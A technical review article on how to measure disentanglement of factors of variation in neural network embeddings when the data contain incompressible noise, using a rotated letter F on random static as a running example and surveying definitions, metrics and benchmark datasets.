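# Measuring whether learned representations disentangle factors of variation when the data contain incompressible noise

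## Factors of variation, nuisance noise and embeddings

A neural network that works on images, sound or text converts each input into a list of numbers and computes everything else from that list. Researchers call the list an embedding, or a representation, and each number in it a code dimension. An image of a thousand pixels might become ten numbers. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) defines a representation as any function of the input, including a random one. Under this definition, ten pixels copied from the top row of the image would qualify, as would ten rolls of a die.

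Much of the vocabulary for what people want from an embedding comes from *Representation Learning* (2012), a review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent. It describes an image as the result of light sources, object shapes and surface materials, which interact in such complex ways that a shadow can look like the edge of an object. These underlying quantities are called factors of variation. They change from one input to the next, mostly independently of each other. A disentangled embedding represents them separately, so that one code dimension (or a small group) follows the light and a different one follows the shape. Someone who needs only the shape can then read it from the dimensions that follow it.

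The usual measures of whether an embedding disentangles the factors of variation work tolerably well when a few labelled quantities account for all the variation in the data, but they become unreliable when most of the variation is random noise.

*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) distinguishes factors from nuisances by their relevance to a task. For someone describing pictures of fruit, the type, colour and size of the fruit are factors, while the background colour and the shadows are nuisances because they change the picture but do not affect the description. For someone studying lighting, the shadows in the same pictures are a factor. Achille and Soatto use a stricter definition, in which a nuisance must affect the data and also be statistically independent of the quantity the task is about. The shadows in the fruit pictures do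 not meet this definition, because a banana casts a banana-shaped shadow, which carries information about the type of fruit. The strict definition is less restrictive than this example suggests, though. Achille and Soatto prove that when the quantity of interest is discrete, one can always write the input as a fixed function of that quantity and some nuisance independent of it.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish removing a nuisance from separating it from the other factors. Invariant features lose information, whereas disentangled features keep it and separate it by factor. Since nobody can be sure which variations a future task will need, they recommend disentangling as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical. This advice seems sensible for factors such as light and shape, but much less so for noise.

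### Counting the bits in a small example

Suppose each image in a dataset is grey, measures 32 by 32 pixels, and shows the same asymmetric shape, such as a capital F, rotated by a whole number of degrees, with all 360 angles equally likely. The background behind the F is static, in which each of the 1,024 pixels takes a random brightness from 0 to 255, independently of its neighbours and of the angle. The angle is the factor of variation, and the static is a nuisance under either definition.

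The tool for comparing them is entropy, which measures how uncertain a quantity is before anyone looks at it. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured the information in a choice among equally likely possibilities by the logarithm of their number. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, a word Shannon credits to J. W. Tukey, and a relay with two positions stores one bit. When the possibilities are not equally likely, the general formula, which Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, is

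H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)),

an average over outcomes x with probabilities p(x). One of Shannon's toy sources emits five letters with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Its entropy works out at 2.12 bits per letter, against 2.32 if all five letters were equally common. Predictability lowers entropy.

The angle has an entropy of log₂ 360, or about 8.5 bits. A single background pixel has nearly as much, log₂ 256 or 8 bits. Entropies of independent quantities add up, so the whole background has 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 bits, about 965 times the angle's entropy. An F that covers a hundred pixels hides 800 of these bits, too few to change the comparison much.

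Storing the background pixel by pixel also takes those 8,192 bits. Shannon's noiseless coding theorem, as Grünwald and Vitányi state it, puts the average length of the best possible code between the entropy and the entropy plus one bit, so no code can beat plain storage of the static on average. *Incompressible noise* here means nuisance variation with no structure to exploit, so that describing it takes about as many bits as storing it.

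A nuisance can take up many bits in raw form and still be compressible. Suppose the background were one flat shade of grey, picked at random for each image. Storing it pixel by pixel would still take 8,192 bits, but a single 8-bit number would describe it completely, and an embedding could set aside one code dimension for it. Describing static completely takes all 1,024 numbers.

The coding theorem concerns averages, so individual backgrounds can be exceptions. An all-black background, for example, is as likely as any other but has a short description. Such exceptions are rare because there are few short descriptions. A fixed code can shorten fewer than one background in 500 by ten bits or more. The corresponding measure for a single string is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the string, and *Organized Complexity* (2016) states that a random sequence has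 no compressed form. The pixels in a real experiment come from a pseudo-random generator, which is a short program with a short seed, so their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. But no ordinary training method will recover the seed from the images, so the static is still incompressible in practice.

The advice to discard as little as possible seems wasteful for these images, because an embedding that kept everything would hold about 965 bits of noise for each bit about the angle.

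Entropy concerns one quantity at a time. To ask what an embedding has captured, one needs mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one quantity saves in describing another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty left in X after one learns Y. If X and Y are independent the saving is zero, as it is for the angle and the static. Replace the F with a square and the image reveals the angle only up to a quarter-turn, because a square looks the same every 90 degrees. The mutual information between image and angle is then log₂ 90, about 6.5 bits, and the missing 2 bits are the ones that would say which quarter-turn it was. An F has no such symmetry, so 8.5 bits is the ceiling.

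The same calculation applies to code dimensions. A dimension that records only whether the F's angle is in the first or second half of the circle has 1 bit of mutual information with the angle. A dimension that copies a corner pixel has 8 bits with the background and none with the angle. No code dimension can have more information about the angle than the image does, because a function of the data can lose information about a factor but cannot add any. This is the data processing inequality, a standard result that Achille and Soatto rely on.

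### InfoGAN and judgement by eye

The phrase "incompressible noise" entered this field with *InfoGAN* (2016), by Chen, Duan and colleagues. *InfoGAN* builds on the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which two networks train against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish those images from real ones. In the standard design, the generator's input is a single vector of random numbers, and nothing in training makes any one number correspond to a recognisable feature. Chen and colleagues split this vector into z, which they treat as a "source of incompressible noise", and c, the latent code, which they reserve for the structured features of the data.

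Splitting the input does not ensure that the images depend on c, since a generator can produce excellent images without using it. Chen and colleagues therefore added a reward for mutual information between c and the generated image. Calculating this exactly requires the probability of each code given an image, which is hard to compute, so they trained an auxiliary network to estimate the code from the image and derived a lower bound from its estimates. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, with a single ten-way code, the bound quickly rose to 2.30 nats (ln 10, or 3.32 bits), the most a ten-way code can carry. An ordinary GAN with the same auxiliary network had little mutual information between code and image.

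In the main experiment on digits, the generator took 62 noise variables, one ten-way code and two continuous codes between −1 and 1. The ten-way code came to control which digit appeared, and one continuous code came to control rotation. As the rotation code increased, digits went from leaning left to leaning right, and details such as stroke thickness changed to keep the result natural. Chen and colleagues extended this code to −2 and 2, outside the training range, and the generator still produced sensible digits.

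The evidence for the rotation code is a grid of pictures. Along each row, one code changes while the other codes and the noise stay fixed, and the digits visibly tilt. This shows that the code changes the slant, but it doesn't measure how much the noise variables change it too. The ten-way code has a 5% error rate when each category is matched to one digit, but there is no such figure for rotation. For faces and chairs, the pictures of each factor come from whichever of five training runs most resembled earlier supervised results. This kind of evidence was common, and Almudévar and Ortega describe early evaluation of disentanglement as largely visual inspection.

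InfoGAN's noise also differs from the static behind the F. The noise enters the generator as 62 random draws, which are incompressible, but the generator turns them into pen strokes, so all the variation the noise adds to an image comes from those 62 numbers. The static goes straight into the pixels and isn't generated from anything smaller than the background itself.

### Why the data alone cannot settle the matter

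Chen and colleagues used no labels, but Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that this does not work in general. If two or more independent factors generate the data, they can be remixed in infinitely many ways into new factors that each depend on every old one, yet have exactly the same probability distribution as the old set. The new factors explain the data equally well. An embedding that separates the old factors perfectly must mix the new ones, and the data cannot show which set is the real one.

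The simplest case has two independent factors that follow the same bell curve. If many examples are plotted with one factor on each axis, the points form a round cloud. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees leaves it looking the same, but each axis now measures an equal mixture of both factors. The proof extends this to other distributions by converting each factor to a bell curve, percentile by percentile, rotating, and converting back.

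Suppose the F's angle and brightness vary continuously, independently and uniformly. An F at 270 degrees and medium brightness is at the 75th percentile for angle and the 50th for brightness, which correspond to standard normal values of 0.67 and 0. Rotating this pair of values by 45 degrees gives 0.48 on both new axes, which converts back to the 68th percentile on each of two new factors. If the F turns to 180 degrees and its brightness stays the same, both new factors fall to the 50th percentile, so changing the angle alone changes both. Yet across the whole dataset, the new factors are as uniform and independent as angle and brightness were.

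*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a short follow-up by the same researchers, stresses that the result holds even with infinite data, so collecting more images does not help. The longer journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (2020), points to a similar 1999 finding by Hyvärinen and Pajunen on nonlinear independent component analysis, the problem of recovering independent signals from an unknown mixture of them.

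Locatello and colleagues acknowledge limits to the theorem. The proof covers only independent factors, though they expect it to extend to dependent ones. More importantly, it concerns arbitrary data. Real data may have structure that suits a well-chosen network, so disentangling without labels remains possible when the model's assumptions match the data. InfoGAN's results on handwritten digits are therefore consistent with the theorem, because its ten-way code and two continuous codes already build in strong assumptions about what digits are like.

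The theorem is about learning, but it also applies to evaluating embeddings. If the images are equally compatible with the angle and with a remix of the angle, a score computed from the images and embeddings alone cannot favour the angle. All six scores that Locatello and colleagues examined need either a substantial number of ground-truth labels, meaning the true factor values, or the full process that generated the data. They trained 12,000 models and found no reliable way to pick out the good ones without such information.

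*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) proves that hints weaker than full labels can also work, such as pairs of inputs that share the value of one factor. The proof allows for a nuisance variable that nobody can measure or hold constant across a pair. If the hints cover every other factor and guarantee that each learned factor is consistent with its true counterpart, those factors are fully disentangled despite the nuisance. For the F images, this means knowing the angles, or which images share an angle, without any description of the static. This is useful because labels for nuisances are seldom available, as Almudévar and Ortega observe, and a complete label for the static would be a copy of the background.

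## Deciding what the embedding must do to pass

Scoring an embedding requires a definition of success, and the field has several competing ones. *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (2023) notes that the definitions of disentanglement are hard to separate from one another. Many of them build on three properties that Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, and Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss*, proposed independently. Ridgeway and Mozer call them modularity, compactness and explicitness. Eastwood and Williams call them disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which is confusing because disentanglement is also the name of the overall goal.

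An embedding is modular if each code dimension carries information about at most one factor. It is compact if only one or a few code dimensions encode each factor. It is explicit if a simple rule, such as a weighted sum, recovers the factor values from the code.

An embedding can have any one of these properties without the other two. Suppose the F varies in brightness as well as angle, and we write both on a scale from 0 to 1, as a and b.

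- The embedding (a + b, a − b) is only explicit. Half the sum of the two numbers gives a and half their difference gives b, but each number depends on both factors and each factor needs both numbers.
- Suppose one dimension records whether the angle is below 180 degrees and another whether it is within 90 degrees of upright. This embedding is only modular. Neither dimension involves brightness, but the angle is split between them, and together they give just the quadrant, about 2 of the angle's 8.5 bits.
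- The single number a + b is only compact. Each factor sits in one dimension, but a total of 1 could mean a dark F at a large angle or a bright F at a small one.

Modularity alone is easy to achieve. It requires each part of the embedding to depend on at most one factor, so an embedding that outputs the same numbers for every image is perfectly modular because it depends on none.

An embedding can also have all three properties while encoding noise. Suppose one code dimension holds the angle in degrees plus the brightness of a corner pixel divided by 256, and another holds the brightness of the F. An F at 40 degrees with a corner pixel of 128 gets 40.5 in the first dimension. This embedding is modular and compact, and rounding down recovers the angle exactly, but 8 of the 16.5 bits in the angle dimension describe noise.

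### Four properties that allow for noise

Almudévar and Ortega object to the three properties because they leave out nuisances and because they assume that the factors are independent. If bananas are usually yellow, a dimension that records the shape of a fruit also says something about its colour, so it cannot be both modular and fully informative about shape. Their remedy is conditional mutual information. I(A;B|C) is the number of bits that knowing A saves in describing B for someone who already knows C. For a code dimension Z that is meant to carry a factor Y of the image X, they ask for four things:

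- **Factors-invariance**, I(Z; other factors | Y) = 0. Someone who knows the angle learns nothing more about the brightness from Z.
- **Nuisances-invariance**, I(Z; N | Y) = 0, where N is the nuisance. Someone who knows the angle learns nothing about the static from Z.
- **Representations-invariance**, I(Y; other dimensions | Z) = 0. Someone who has read Z learns nothing more about the angle from the rest of the embedding.
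- **Explicitness**, I(Y; X | whole embedding) = 0. Someone who has the embedding learns nothing more about the angle from the image.

This definition of explicitness is weaker than Ridgeway and Mozer's, because it requires the information to be present but doesn't require it to be easy to read. An embedding that encoded the angle in a way that was very hard to decode would still satisfy this definition.

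The dimension whose value is 40.5 fails only nuisances-invariance, by 8 bits. Almudévar and Ortega say that earlier work typically neither discusses nor measures this property, and suggest this may be because the nuisance's distribution is hard to estimate.

They then reduce the four properties to two. Z is *minimal* for Y if I(Z;X|Y) = 0, or equivalently I(Z;X) = I(Z;Y), so that everything Z holds concerns Y. Z is *sufficient* for Y if I(Y;X|Z) = 0, or equivalently I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), so that Z holds everything the image reveals about Y. The two versions of minimality agree because Z is computed from the image alone, so its information splits exactly into a part about Y and a remainder:

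I(Z;X) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X|Y).

The dimension that reads 40.5 holds 16.5 bits of information, of which 8.5 are about the angle and 8 are not, so it is sufficient for the angle but only about 51% minimal. A dimension that records only which half of the circle the angle is in holds 1 bit, all of it about the angle. It is fully minimal, but it holds only about 12% of the information about the angle.

Almudévar and Ortega prove two theorems that link these definitions to the four properties. The first is that a minimal dimension is both factors-invariant and nuisances-invariant. The other factors and the static can influence Z only through the image, so if the image adds no information about Z once the angle is known, they add none either.

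The second theorem is that Z is sufficient exactly when it is representations-invariant and the whole embedding is explicit. If Z contains all the image's information about the angle, then so does the whole embedding, and the other dimensions can add nothing because they are computed from the same image. Conversely, if the whole embedding contains all this information and the other dimensions add none to what is in Z, then Z must contain it all.

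The first theorem shows that minimality and sufficiency together imply the four properties. The converse is false, although Almudévar and Ortega describe the two sides as equivalent. Suppose a dimension holds the angle, plus half a degree whenever either the F or the corner pixel, but not both, is brighter than average. Neither the F's brightness nor the static alone helps to predict the half degree. The dimension therefore has all four properties, but it still holds one bit about the image that is unrelated to the angle. Minimality is the stricter test, and Almudévar and Ortega prefer it partly because it detects such joint effects.

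### What "recovered up to" means

No one expects an unsupervised network to output temperature in degrees, so researchers usually claim only that the embedding recovers the factors "up to" some class of changes. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the three standard classes with an electrical circuit whose factors are temperature, resistance, current and voltage.

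The strictest class allows only reordering and rescaling of the factors. An embedding would pass if its four coordinates were twice the temperature, the negative of the resistance, half the current and three times the voltage. A looser class also allows a monotonic distortion of each coordinate, such as the cube of the resistance. Each coordinate still follows one factor, and anyone who knows the distortion can undo it. Another class instead allows an invertible linear mix, in which every coordinate is a weighted sum of all four factors. Solving linear equations recovers the factors, but no coordinate corresponds to a single factor.

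The embedding (a + b, a − b) fails under the first two allowances and passes under the third. Each score has one of these allowances built in, and Joshi and colleagues show that using a score outside its allowance gives systematically wrong results. The remix of angle and brightness in the proof by Locatello and colleagues falls outside all three because it both bends and mixes the factors.

### Why an angle needs two coordinates

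The embeddings so far have stored the angle as one number, which causes trouble where 360 degrees wraps back to 0. An F at 359 degrees looks almost the same as an F at 1 degree, but its number is 358 higher. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* that the map from rotations to angles is discontinuous at this point, whereas the units of a neural network are typically continuous.

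No single number can change smoothly as the F turns and still have a different value at every angle. The number must return to its starting value after a full turn, so it has to rise and fall, and on the way down it repeats values it had on the way up. Two numbers, the cosine and sine of the angle, are enough because they give the position of a point that moves smoothly around a circle. The cosine is the same at 40 and 320 degrees, but the sine is different. Rotations in three dimensions need at least five numbers, as Zhou and colleagues show.

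Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, trained sixteen network architectures to predict the rotation of photographs. The median across architectures of the mean error was 15.42 degrees when the networks output the angle as one number, and 2.55 degrees when they output its cosine and sine. The one-number networks did worse even though their training objective measured error around the circle, which puts 359 degrees close to 1 degree. Woehrer attributes this partly to the single output and partly to the awkward shape of that objective. The lowest median, 1.86 degrees, came from networks with 360 outputs, one per degree, whose training gave partial credit to neighbouring degrees.

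A test that demands one dimension per factor would therefore penalize an embedding for representing the angle properly. Ridgeway and Mozer leave compactness out of their definition partly for this reason, and partly because spare dimensions make training easier. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, add that factors such as facial expression are unlikely to fit on one axis. Even Eastwood and Williams, who do score compactness, accept that a factor on a circle may spread over several dimensions. In their embeddings of rendered teapots, several dimensions resembled the sine and cosine of the viewing angle. Almudévar and Ortega's definitions can accommodate this because they allow a group of dimensions in place of a single one. For the F, the cosine and sine together should be minimal and sufficient for the angle.

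Giving a network a circular space does not guarantee that it learns the circle. *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them* (2023) describes encoders trained on rotated L-shapes in images of 32 by 32 pixels, almost the same setting as the F. Some encoders traced a figure 8, which crosses itself, so very different rotations got the same embedding. An embedding can also form a circle when the factor is not continuous. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that this circle behaves like seven separate states, with nothing meaningful between Monday and Tuesday.

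### Defining disentanglement by transformations

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, define disentanglement in terms of the ways the world can change. They imagine an object on a grid that can move horizontally, move vertically, or change colour around a wheel of hues. An object that steps off one edge of the grid reappears at the opposite edge. Each kind of change alters only one aspect of the object. They call an embedding disentangled if it divides into independent subspaces, each affected by only one kind of change. Changing the world and then encoding it must also give the same result as encoding it and then making the corresponding change to the embedding.

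Turning the F by ten degrees must change the angle's part of the embedding in a way that depends only on that part, and must leave the brightness part unchanged. Under a stricter, linear version of the definition, each change must act as multiplication by a fixed matrix. The cosine and sine of the angle satisfy this version, since a ten-degree turn of the F rotates their point ten degrees around its circle. Higgins and colleagues construct the same kind of embedding for their grid, with two real coordinates for each of the three factors. The network they trained on the grid used one number per factor and lost the wrap-around at the edges.

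This definition requires modularity but not compactness. It also permits any choice of axes within a subspace. If an embedding measures the F's angle from 30 degrees off upright, the cosine and sine of that angle are a linear mix of the usual pair, and there is no reason to prefer either pair. For the F, the test should therefore allow any invertible linear mix within the angle's pair, but no mixing between that pair and the brightness.

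The definition depends on a list of changes chosen in advance, and not every list works. For example, turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then 90 degrees about another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order, so rotations about the three axes must share one subspace.

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021) raise a more basic objection in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*. They prove that no continuous encoder can put such transformations into a subspace of their own for all possible images, because some images are symmetric. A triangle looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees, so its angle subspace would have to hold two different values for one image. The encoder would then have to jump between values for nearby images, such as a triangle with one corner slightly damaged. In their experiments, standard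 unsupervised models separated rotation from other factors when the only digit was a 4 but failed with all ten digits. They propose letting each transformation act on the whole embedding. A dataset with a single asymmetric shape avoids the problem, so separate subspaces remain a fair demand for the F.

### Whether to discard the noise or separate it

Replacing the static behind the F with new static also leaves the angle unchanged. Under the symmetry-based definition, the embedding's component in the angle's subspace must therefore stay the same, but the rest of the embedding may either encode the static or discard it. Researchers disagree about which is better.

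Achille and Soatto argue that an embedding should drop nuisance information. They call a sufficient embedding minimal if it holds the least information about the input of any sufficient embedding, and they prove that a sufficient embedding is as insensitive as possible to nuisances exactly when it is minimal. For example, a sufficient embedding of the F images must hold 8.5 bits about the angle. If it holds 20 bits in all, the other 11.5 must describe something independent of the angle, which is a nuisance by definition. They worry that a classifier will find chance links between nuisances and labels in its training data and rely on them. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, finding that the optimal encoder ignores every change to the input that leaves the prediction target's probabilities the same.

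Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, advise discarding little, and both Eastwood and Williams and Carbonneau and colleagues repeat this advice. Discarding too much can remove information that a task needs. The position and orientation of a nose are nuisances for recognising the nose, but they are factors for recognising the face. *On Making SE(2)-Invariant Networks Optimal* (2026) gives the example of a face whose features have been moved and turned at random. A network that ignores the position and orientation of each feature separately cannot tell it from a real face.

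Part of the disagreement disappears once one specifies whether a criterion applies to a single dimension or to the whole embedding. Eastwood and Williams argue that invariance follows from good separation, since moving an object changes the position dimensions and leaves the rest alone. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025), which concerns representations in brains as well as networks, makes a similar distinction. A "copycat" network that passes its input along is sufficient for everything, so a test of sufficiency alone proves little. But it would be absurd to demand minimality of an entire brain, whose light receptors exist to preserve the input, so the demand makes sense only for a particular circuit. By the same reasoning, an embedding with a clean cosine and sine in two dimensions and a copy of the static in 1,024 others represents the angle well, and whether the other 1,024 matter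 depends on the use.

Robot control offers some evidence that a model can first separate nuisance factors and later discard them. Chun, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models*, measured how the features of image and video models shifted when lighting, background, camera position or sensor noise changed while the scene stayed the same. They calculated how much of the shift lay outside the directions that distinguish ordinary scenes. This share was 0.799 for the image editor FLUX.2 and 0.594 for the video model Wan2.2, and the robot policies trained from them succeeded in 89.0% and 46.5% of visually altered tests, respectively. After training, the FLUX.2 policy responded less to all of these nuisances. For sensor noise, however, the share was only loosely related to success. FLUX.2 and a version of it trained from scratch had nearly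 equal shares, 0.773 and 0.778, but succeeded in 94.9% and 62.0% of tests.

Few tasks could need the exact static behind an F, but some do, so the choice depends on the use.

Someone interpreting an embedding reads its dimensions one at a time. Each dimension they read must vary with only one factor and not with the noise, but the dimensions they don't read can encode anything.

Control means changing a factor by changing the embedding. Rotating the F in a particular image without changing its background requires an embedding that keeps the static, in dimensions separate from the angle. An embedding used to generate a new image of an F at a chosen angle can discard the static, because the generator can sample its own, as InfoGAN's does.

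Discarding noise helps when predictions must hold up under new conditions, since a predictor cannot rely on noise that the embedding leaves out. But a minimal embedding is not necessarily robust, because a nuisance can be linked to the factor. Woehrer found that photographs saved as JPEG files contain a faint grid that turns with the picture when software rotates it. Some networks learned to read the angle from this grid. Saving the rotated test images again raised one network's mean error from 2.84 to 24.45 degrees. The grid carries real information about the angle, so a minimal embedding could include it.

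The table matches each use to a criterion. A "group" is the set of code dimensions assigned to one factor, such as the cosine and sine of the angle.

| Use | What to do with the noise | Acceptable recovery | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting individual dimensions | Keep it out of the dimensions people read | Up to order, scale and monotonic distortion | Each group minimal for its factor |
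| Editing one factor of an existing input | Keep it, in separate dimensions | Up to a linear mix within each group | Each group minimal and sufficient; the rest of the input recoverable from the other dimensions |
| Generating new inputs with a chosen factor value | Discard it | Up to a linear mix within each group | Each group minimal and sufficient |
| Robust prediction of a known factor | Discard it | Up to any invertible linear mix | Factor easy to read from the whole embedding, with as little else as possible; accuracy holds when the nuisance changes |
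| Tasks not yet known | Discard only what no plausible task needs | Up to any invertible linear mix | As many factors as possible easy to read |

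## Building a test dataset with a known factor and controllable noise

Testing an embedding against these criteria requires images with a known true angle and an adjustable noise level. The datasets researchers usually choose record every factor exactly, but almost none contain noise.

### The standard datasets

The most common choice is *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017), a set of small black-and-white pictures. Each shows a square, an ellipse or a heart in one of 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 32 positions along each axis. Every combination appears exactly once, which makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images, and Matthey and colleagues state that they added no noise. Burgess and Kim (2018) did the same with rendered scenes in *3D Shapes Dataset*. The floor, wall and object take ten hues each, and the object comes in eight sizes, four shapes and 15 orientations, which run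 only from −30 to 30 degrees according to TensorFlow's catalogue of datasets.

Two other datasets show solid objects from many directions. Cars3D contains computer renderings of cars at 24 angles, 15 degrees apart. SmallNORB contains photographs of 50 toys under six lighting conditions, from nine camera elevations and 18 compass directions. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) describes both and introduces a fifth dataset, MPI3D, in which a robot arm holds a 3D-printed object in front of three cameras. MPI3D contains photographs of every combination of six colours, six shapes, two sizes, three camera heights, three background colours and 40 positions for each of the arm's two joints. It also contains two renderings of each of these million combinations, one realistic and one crude.

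| Dataset | Factors | Images | Bits that identify one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 5 | 737,280 | 19.5 |
| 3D Shapes | 6 | 480,000 | 18.9 |
| Cars3D | 3 | 17,568 | 14.1 |
| SmallNORB | 5 | 48,600 | 15.6 |
| MPI3D (each version) | 7 | 1,036,800 | 20.0 |

The last column is the entropy of an image drawn at random from the dataset. A dSprites image has 4,096 pixels, but 19.5 bits are enough to identify it, and the five factors account for all 19.5 bits. Locatello and colleagues therefore treat dSprites, 3D Shapes, Cars3D and SmallNORB as deterministic functions of their factors.

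One can still treat some factors as nuisances. If only orientation matters in dSprites, then shape, size and position are nuisances that together carry 14.2 bits. But these nuisances are labelled and fit into four code dimensions, so testing invariance to nuisances on dSprites is the same as testing invariance to factors. The MPI3D photographs are a partial exception, because real lenses and surfaces add imperfections that no factor describes. However, the dataset has only one photograph of each combination of factors, so nobody can compare two photographs that differ only in their imperfections.

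*L-VAE* (2025) still uses dSprites and MPI3D, along with two similar datasets. Falcor3D has 233,000 views of a living room with seven lighting and camera factors, and Isaac3D has 737,000 views of a robot arm in a kitchen with nine factors.

### Datasets with added noise

For their comparison of training methods, Locatello and colleagues made three versions of dSprites with added randomness. In Noisy-dSprites, uniform random noise fills the background behind a white shape, and the program draws new noise every time it samples an image. Noise covering the whole image in 8-bit grey would take 32,768 bits, nearly 1,700 times as many as all the factors together. In Color-dSprites, a separate random number between 0.5 and 1 scales each colour channel, so the nuisance consists of three numbers.

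Scream-dSprites places a random patch of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream* behind the shape, shifts the patch's colours by one random number per channel, and shows the shape by inverting the colours underneath it. The background is visually busy but compressible, because a network that had stored the painting could describe any background with five numbers, two for the patch's position and three for its colour shifts. Scream-dSprites therefore tests whether an encoder handles clutter, and only Noisy-dSprites tests it on incompressible noise.

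*Evaluating the Efficiency of Latent Spaces via the Coupling-Matrix* (Yavuz and Yanikoglu, 2025) uses variants of the MNIST handwritten digits whose designs date from 2007 and 2008. The variants place white digits on random pixels, place them on patches of natural images, or rotate them by a random angle between 0 and 360 degrees. Each variant has 10,000 training, 2,000 validation and 50,000 test images. In the natural-image variant, each pixel takes the brighter value of the digit and the background, so a bright patch can hide part of a digit. The rotated digits have clean backgrounds and the digits on random pixels are upright, so neither variant tests whether an encoder can find a digit's angle in noise.

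*On Deep Multi-View Representation Learning* (2016) used pairs of digit images. The first image in each pair shows a digit rotated by up to 45 degrees in either direction. The second shows a different example of the same digit, with uniform noise added to each pixel and the resulting values capped at 1. The two images share only the digit's identity, so identity is the factor, and rotation and noise are nuisances. Because of the cap, fully white pixels stay fully white, so the noise appears around the pen strokes but hardly at all on them.

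Dutton (2020), in *Adversarial Canonical Correlation Analysis*, objected to this dataset because of the noise. Dutton's models divide the embedding into a part for what two images share and a private part for each image, and no private part of reasonable size could encode independent noise from every pixel. Dutton therefore built Tangled MNIST, in which the second image has its own rotation angle instead of the noise. The angle is useful for testing whether private information goes to the right place, because one can check which part of the embedding contains it. But replacing the noise also removes the difficulty that a test of noise should pose. *Simultaneous Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) uses a compromise, Perlin noise, which is a smooth, cloud-like texture of random strength in which neighbouring pixels have similar values.

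Recent benchmarks add noise in several other places. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) raises the noise level in steps and plots how well a linear probe recovers the true state at each one, which is more informative than a single noisy dataset. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) covers a set share of each image with a random mask and multiplies the colours of digits and clothes by a random number. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) appends between 48 and 768 dimensions of Gaussian noise to finished embeddings and checks whether the scores still rank the methods in the same order. This tests only the scores, because the encoders never see the noise.

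### A recipe for the rotated F

None of these datasets combines a full circle of angles with noise of adjustable size and strength, but such a dataset is easy to make. Each image has a capital F at the centre of a black 32-by-32 background. The F is 10 pixels tall and 6 wide, with strokes 2 pixels thick. Drawing it at high resolution, rotating it and then shrinking it smooths its edges into shades of grey. A one-degree turn moves the far end of the F by only about a tenth of a pixel, so without this smoothing the image might not change. The angle is chosen uniformly from the 360 whole degrees, independently of everything else.

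The noise can fill only the background or cover the F as well. Background noise leaves the shape intact, so the image still determines the angle to the nearest degree. Noise added to every pixel also degrades the shape. This second version is closer to what a camera sensor does, and it is the one with a computable limit on accuracy. Storing the sums of image and noise as uncapped floating-point numbers is best, because a cap would remove noise from the brightest pixels, as it does in the two-view digits.

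The dataset needs separate controls for the strength of the noise and its dimension, which is the number of independent random numbers that go into one image. Enlarging the canvas from 32 by 32 to 64 by 64 pixels while keeping the F the same size raises the dimension from 1,024 to 4,096. The angle stays exactly as recoverable as before, because the F never reaches the added pixels. Giving each 4-by-4 block of pixels a single random value lowers the dimension from 1,024 to 64, but it also makes the angle easier to recover, because subtracting one pixel from another in the same block cancels their shared noise and exposes the edge of the F.

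Natural photographs can replace the static. To build *SI-SCORE*, Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) cut 614 objects out of photographs and pasted them onto 867 uncluttered backgrounds. In the rotation images, they combined each of 18 angles, 20 degrees apart, with each of four object sizes for every pairing of object and background. This crossing is worth copying because it keeps the background from being correlated with angle. However, a limited stock of photographs is a compressible nuisance. Once all 867 backgrounds are known, fewer than 10 bits are enough to identify one, so the test images need backgrounds that are absent from the encoder's training data.

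Static generated once and saved has the same problem. A network that sees the same 10,000 noisy images repeatedly can learn to recognise each background. Drawing new static at every training step prevents this.

A fresh-noise pair consists of two copies of one drawing of the F, each with its own independent field of static. Any difference between the two embeddings is then due to the static. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* calls this kind of arrangement match pairing and measures the average squared distance between the two codes, which should be zero in the dimensions that hold the shared factor. The measurement needs no angle labels. The generator can also make the opposite pair, with the same static and two different angles. *SplitJEPA* (2026) includes a control worth adopting. It runs the same procedure on matched pairs, which share four of eight hidden variables,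 and on pairs whose second members have been shuffled. A result that also appears with the shuffled pairs cannot come from what the matched partners share.

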